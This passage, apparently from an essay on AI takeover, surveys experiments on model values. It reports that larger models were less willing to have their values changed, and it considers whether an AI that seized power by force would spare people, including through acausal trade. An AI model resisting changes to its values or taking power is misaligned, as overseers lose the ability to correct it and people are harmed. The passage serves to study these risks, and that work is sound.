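Present models also do not show a clear trend towards kindness as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent values, that these values were more alike across models, and that larger models usually had preferences against outcomes in which an AI held power by force. This is encouraging, since such preferences might stop an AI from taking over. But Jotautaitė and colleagues found no steady improvement in how newer models judged the treatment of animals, and the kill rates in the tractor game did not follow capability either. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences changed most with context, and those of the small Llama 8B changed least.

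Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, according to Mazeika and colleagues. If that continued, an AI that began by caring slightly about other minds might protect that care, but it might equally protect a preference for AIs over people. An AI could also want to keep its values and still come to understand them differently, as Habryka fears. No experiment has tested whether a model still cares about anyone after reflecting for the equivalent of centuries or rebuilding itself many times.

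Experiments are also relevant to whether an AI would spare people for the sake of distant strangers or simulators. In 2024 Oesterheld and several colleagues tested models on puzzles like Newcomb's problem, separating questions with an agreed answer from those on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second, though the models varied considerably. An AI that favours evidential decision theory might take acausal trade seriously. But these answers may not predict how a model would act, because it gives up nothing by taking one box in a written puzzle. Zhou and Ackerman's models did not write better essays to get an outcome they had said they wanted.
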